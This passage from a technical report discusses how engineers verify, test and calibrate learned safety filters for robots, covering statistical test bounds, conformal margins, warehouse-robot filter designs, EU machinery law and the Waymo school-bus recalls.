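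*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces the looseness by joining all the steps into one large graph and bounding it as a whole. Its program can split either the range of a state or the on-off status of a neuron. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier tools but still calls scalability the central obstacle. It says existing solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

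### Training networks that are easier to prove

A common approach alternates between running a verifier to find a state that breaks a condition and training the network to correct it there. Li and colleagues note that the final network may still be hard to verify. They recommend putting the verifier's bounds into the training loss, so that training improves the worst case in each box of states instead of the value at each sample. If a box doesn't improve, the program splits it. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, this made the model five times faster to verify.

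Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, remove the separate check. Their loss uses bounds over the whole forbidden region, all the starting states and the whole boundary, so a loss of zero is itself a proof. The method succeeded from all ten random starts on each of 13 test systems with up to nine state variables. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average. FOSSIL, an established tool that alternates training and checking, averaged 47.7 seconds on the same system and succeeded in eight of ten runs. On a system with exponential terms, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds, while the set-based method took 19 seconds.

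Larger networks didn't always help. On a linear system with four variables, the simplest of three designs always succeeded, while the deepest succeeded in 30–50% of runs. The simplest design never succeeded on the system with exponential terms. None of the 13 systems has a free control input, so these proofs show only that a fixed system is safe, not that a filter can always find a safe action.

Alavi and colleagues obtain proofs for much larger systems by requiring a special structure. In their traffic model, adding cars to any stretch of road never leads to fewer cars anywhere later. Adding cars to a forbidden state must also never make it permitted. They build a neural network whose output never falls as its inputs rise. The worst case in a box is then always at a known corner, so the program needs to simulate only from corners. For a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables,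 the proof took 13 minutes and 13,666 samples.

The car approaching a wall has this structure because being closer to the wall or moving faster is never an advantage. A robot avoiding a round obstacle on an open floor doesn't, because a robot that is further along may already be past the obstacle. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to most obstacle avoidance.

A proof for one arrangement of obstacles also doesn't cover another. Bhave and Khound describe the robot's state relative to a single obstacle, so that one barrier can serve every map. This works only if the relative state is enough to predict how it will change. For example, an aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it, whereas one approaching from above can brake with its engines. If the relative state leaves out the obstacle's direction, the barrier can't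 distinguish the two cases.

Their theorem also assumes that one action can satisfy the conditions for all nearby obstacles at once. Bhave and Khound checked their trained barriers on sampled boxes and states, which they say gives a statistical estimate, not a proof.

### What clean test runs show

Statistical limits don't require access to the network. Suppose a system fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

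p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.3%, which means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The bound is not an estimate of how often the system fails.

The filters for the Skittles bag prevented every spill in 60 lifts, but by this rule their failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. The arm that avoided a juicer had no violations in 20 trials, so its rate could be as high as 14%.

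Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in ten million hours, testers need about 30 million hours without a failure. Running day and night, one robot would take about 3,400 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take more than three. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. Retraining the planner restarts the count, because the old runs tested a different system.

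Independent trials are easy to overcount. A run with 1,000 steps counts as one trial, because each step depends on the one before. Repeating a run in the same room also provides little evidence about other rooms.

Sampling states instead of running the robot can also be misleading. *Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) bounds the share of a region where a learned condition fails, assuming the test states come from the same uniform distribution as the training states. A filtered robot doesn't visit states uniformly, because it often slides along the boundary. Suppose a barrier is wrong in a strip 1 cm wide around an obstacle of radius 1 m, in a room 10 m square. The strip covers less than 0.1% of the floor, and there is about an even chance that 1,000 random positions will all miss it. But a robot that slides around the obstacle could spend several seconds in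 the strip.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses past errors to set the margin added to a network's output. Ravula and Ramesh list it, along with exact verification, among the ways to make learned barriers more reliable.

Suppose engineers measure the network's largest overestimate of the distance to spare in each of 99 runs. They rank these errors from smallest to largest, and the 95th is 0.3 m. If the next run is like the others, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between and after the recorded ones. Only five of those positions are above the 95th, so the next run has at most a 5% chance of an error greater than 0.3 m. The engineers therefore subtract 0.3 m from every output.

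This method works for any network, however large or badly trained, although a bad one needs a large margin. With n recorded runs, the smallest failure probability it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a thousand needs at least 999 runs.

The guarantee is also an average over all runs. If 5% of runs involve a glass door, the network could be wrong about every glass door and still meet the limit.

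The main assumption is that future runs resemble the recorded ones, but the correction can make that false. Once the filter subtracts 0.3 m, it intervenes earlier and the robot goes to different places, where the network's errors may be larger. This may have happened with the arm barrier that failed on random obstacles. Engineers therefore need to record new runs with the corrected filter, and to do so again after each change to the planner.

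### What proofs and tests leave open

A proof applies to a model of the robot, so it may not hold for the real robot. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) proves its conditions for every system within a stated error of the model, and notes that the guarantee is only as strong as that error bound. For the car at 10 m/s, a proof that covers any deceleration from 4 to 5 m/s² requires a stopping distance of 12.5 m instead of 10 m. The proof does not cover a wet road where the car brakes at less than 4 m/s².

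Perception is harder to include in a proof. A proof about position and speed assumes both are known, to within any margin allowed for sensor error. A proof for a barrier that works from camera images would have to cover every image the camera might produce of a dangerous scene, and nobody has a formula for that set.

Tests on the real robot include its brakes and cameras, so the 3/n bound accounts for their errors at the rate they occur in testing. If nobody tested on a wet floor, the bound does not apply to wet floors.

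Both methods also depend on someone defining the forbidden region correctly. A robot can provably avoid every obstacle on its map and still drive into a glass table that nobody added to the map. Testers can also record 1,000 runs without a failure because they counted collisions but not the times the robot blocked a fire exit.

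## Deciding what learned avoidance may be trusted with

Proofs and test runs show how often a component may be wrong, but the harm an error does depends on whether anything else in the machine catches it. An engineer who can't prove that a network is correct can still design the machine so that most of the network's mistakes cause delays rather than injuries.

### One warehouse robot, three arrangements

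Suppose a robot carries pallets along warehouse aisles at 2 m/s, and a learned planner chooses its speed and direction from camera images. A worker in a dark jacket is kneeling in the aisle to read a label. Nearly everyone in the training images was standing. The forbidden region contains every state in which the robot is moving and touching a person.

If the planner works alone, nothing checks its output. It may misclassify the worker as part of the shelving, miscalculate the braking distance, or choose a slightly risky route because a detour would make the delivery late. Any of these can cause a collision.

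A learned filter checks each action the planner proposes, but it helps only if it is right when the planner is wrong. Suppose that in separate tests, each network misjudges one encounter with a person in 100. If their errors are independent, both fail in one encounter in 10,000. But if both use the same camera, and glare or an unusual posture makes both miss the person in one encounter in 500, the collision rate is at least 20 times as high. Separate encoders help, as they did in the maze with the movable block, but two networks trained on the same images can still both fail to recognise a kneeling worker.

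An independent filter can use a laser scanner and a short program that compares the measured distance with the distance the robot needs to stop. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 0.5 m before braking and 1 m while braking. In those 1.25 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 2 m. The filter brakes whenever anything in the robot's path comes within 3.5 m, plus a margin for scanner error, so it doesn't need to recognise the kneeling worker as a person.

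This arrangement can still fail. The scanner may miss a glass panel, or a load that sticks out above the height it scans. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 6.1 m to stop instead of 3.5 m. A worker may also step out from behind a rack only 1.7 m ahead. The robot has enough room to stop only if it is travelling at 1 m/s or less, so it has to slow down at blind corners.

| Arrangement | What the planner and the check share | Single faults that can cause a collision |
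|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | There is no separate check | Any serious mistake by the planner |
| Learned planner, learned filter | Often the camera, the encoder and gaps in the training data | An image that misleads both networks, or a mislabelled state that the planner's search finds |
| Learned planner, independent filter | The brakes and the floor | An object the scanner misses, or brakes weaker than the program assumes |

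With the independent filter, most of the planner's mistakes only delay the robot. If the planner keeps proposing to drive through the worker, the robot waits until the worker moves. Engineers can also retrain the planner without redoing the filter's safety proof, as long as the robot's dynamics and the forbidden region stay the same.

The fallback needs to be designed as carefully as the filter. It has to work without the planner and start if the scanner's signal disappears. Stopping is a suitable fallback in most warehouse aisles, but a robot that stops in front of a fire exit could block an evacuation.

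### What a filter costs in performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves that a suitable filter doesn't reduce the best performance a safe agent can achieve. This answers part of the common objection that filters make robots overly cautious or leave them stuck, which several experiments described earlier support.

The theorem concerns a "perfect" filter, which meets two conditions:

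- Every action that leaves the filter keeps the system in the maximal safe set.
- The filter never changes an action that was already safe.

The agent trains with this filter in place, as if it were part of the environment, and earns reward for the action the robot actually carries out. Oh and colleagues prove that the robot then stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter. A policy that earns within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment also earns within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in use.

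The best reward an agent can earn in the filtered environment equals the reward of the best safe policy. That policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter never changes them and the policy earns the same reward as it would without the filter. No agent can do better in the filtered environment, because the robot carries out only safe actions whatever the agent proposes.

The proof needs several assumptions besides a perfect filter. Every training run starts in the safe set, which can't be empty. Rewards are bounded, and the dynamics, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. An action counts as safe only if every outcome possible under the model stays in the safe set. If the model allows a worker to appear directly in front of a moving robot at any moment, the robot can't safely move at all. The designers therefore have to assume limits on what people might do, and the guarantee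 holds only if people stay within those limits.

The theorem doesn't apply to overly cautious filters, because they fail the second condition. The jointly trained filter in the maze was far from perfect in this sense, since it often stopped the ball short of its goal. Even an exact barrier filter can fail the condition. With α = 1, it limits a robot 2 m from a wall to an approach speed of 2 m/s, although braking at 2 m/s² could stop the robot in time from 2.8 m/s.

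The theorem is more helpful for robots that get stuck. The quadrotor stopped at a wall because its planner kept commanding it to fly straight ahead. An agent that trains with the filter earns little reward while it is stuck, so training favors finding a way around. Oh and colleagues note earlier reports of "chattering", in which a planner that doesn't account for its filter repeatedly triggers overrides and the robot oscillates. The robot dog experiment also suggests that training matters, since success fell sharply when policy updates ignored the filter's corrections. But the theorem describes the best policy and doesn't limit how long an agent takes to find it. Algorithms that train large neural networks rarely have a proof of convergence, so a robot may still learn to wait at the wall.

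Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. One used a learned value network to estimate whether the car was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed time. The simulation-based filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The value network's filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two methods that trained without a filter. Policies trained with either filter ended with rewards at least as high as policies trained with those two methods. The walls and pillars never moved, so these tasks were easier than the randomly generated obstacle courses on which other methods failed.

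The simulation-based filter also shows a good way to use a learned component. Its fallback policy is a trained network and can be wrong. But if the fallback would steer the car into a pillar, the simulation predicts the crash and the filter rejects the proposed action. The car then continues with the fallback that passed the check one step earlier. As long as the simulation is accurate, a poor fallback policy makes the car more cautious rather than making it crash. On a real robot, a slippery floor could make the simulation wrong.

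### Hazards that a scanner can't measure

The case for learned constraints is strong where geometry can't capture the hazard, especially when the alternative is no constraint. A laser scanner can't tell that a bag of sweets is about to spill. The learned filter described earlier prevented most such spills, and requiring a geometric description would have meant having no filter. Similarly, a scanner can measure the shape of a slope but not whether the soil will give way under a wheel.

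The usual safeguards for such a filter, a check for unfamiliar situations and a safe fallback, both help, but neither is fully reliable. In the block-pulling task, a threshold on disagreement between networks only cut failures from 30% to 20% of trials. Disagreement also failed to flag the slippery zone, where all the networks made the same mistake. Stopping is not always a safe fallback either, since an arm that freezes while holding a tilted bag may keep spilling, and a vehicle that brakes halfway down a muddy slope may slide.

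A sensible precaution is to let the learned part add forbidden states but never remove any. The filter can do this by taking the lower of two safety margins, one measured by a scanner and one estimated by a learned network. If the scanner gives +1.2 and the network gives −0.3, the filter uses −0.3 and the robot stops. The robot also stops if the scanner gives −0.2 and the network gives +2. A faulty network can cause needless stops, but it can't allow the robot into an area that the scanner's margin forbids.

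This doesn't help with oil on the floor if only the network can detect it. For such hazards, designers have to limit the damage from a missed detection, for instance by keeping people out of the area or by driving slowly, since halving the speed reduces the energy of a collision to a quarter.

### What European machinery law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will cover new warehouse robots sold in the EU from 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 directive it replaces remains in force. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the start date was originally 14 January and was later corrected.

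The regulation allows machine learning in safety functions. But a safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must undergo assessment by an outside body, as a summary from the European Parliament explains. The same applies to machines with such systems built in. If an autonomous machine's control system is self-evolving, the regulation adds three requirements:

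- It must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on safety decisions made by software, and someone must keep that data for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in use or also networks that stop changing once training ends (Cristal Standards, 2025). Most deployed networks stop changing, so the answer determines whether these requirements apply to most learned filters.

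Other requirements apply to both learned and hand-written systems. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a protective device must stop the moving parts, or prevent them from starting, if one of its components fails. A scanner that triggers the brakes when its signal disappears fits the second requirement well. It is harder to apply to a learned filter, because a network that overlooks a kneeling worker may show no sign of a fault.

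A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position. The machine's control system must keep performing its safety functions even while following the supervisor's orders.

These rules are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves the main requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the machinery regulation. The European Commission must write the new requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only to improve performance or convenience. A learned filter would therefore have a safety function, but a learned route planner behind an independent filter might not, which would give manufacturers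 a legal reason to separate the two.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

The machinery regulation excludes motor vehicles, which the EU covers under a separate approval law. In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One recall shows how an avoidance rule can fail on public roads.

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi company Waymo after one of its cars in Georgia stopped for a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed near students who were getting off.

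Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars waiting for a bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated every affected car so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped.

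The recall report doesn't state whether a network made the predictions, so the case is not direct evidence about learned boundaries. The case does show that changing one component can alter which of two rules takes precedence. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July, but those miles came before the release that caused the fault. A filter based on distance alone wouldn't have kept the cars from passing stopped buses illegally, because a car can do that with metres to spare, so the check has to recognise the bus's signals.

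The violations continued after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

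The car had stopped and asked for help, as a good uncertainty check should make it do, but one wrong answer from the assistant was then enough to cause the violation. If the car had waited until its own cameras showed the stop arms folded away, the assistant's mistake would only have delayed the car. The European rule that a machine must keep performing its safety functions during remote supervision addresses this kind of fault, but it doesn't apply to cars.

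When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said it believed its fixes were sufficient, and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. But not every violation leads to a citation. The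 earliest incident in Waymo's recall report, which the company found through its own monitoring, never led to one.
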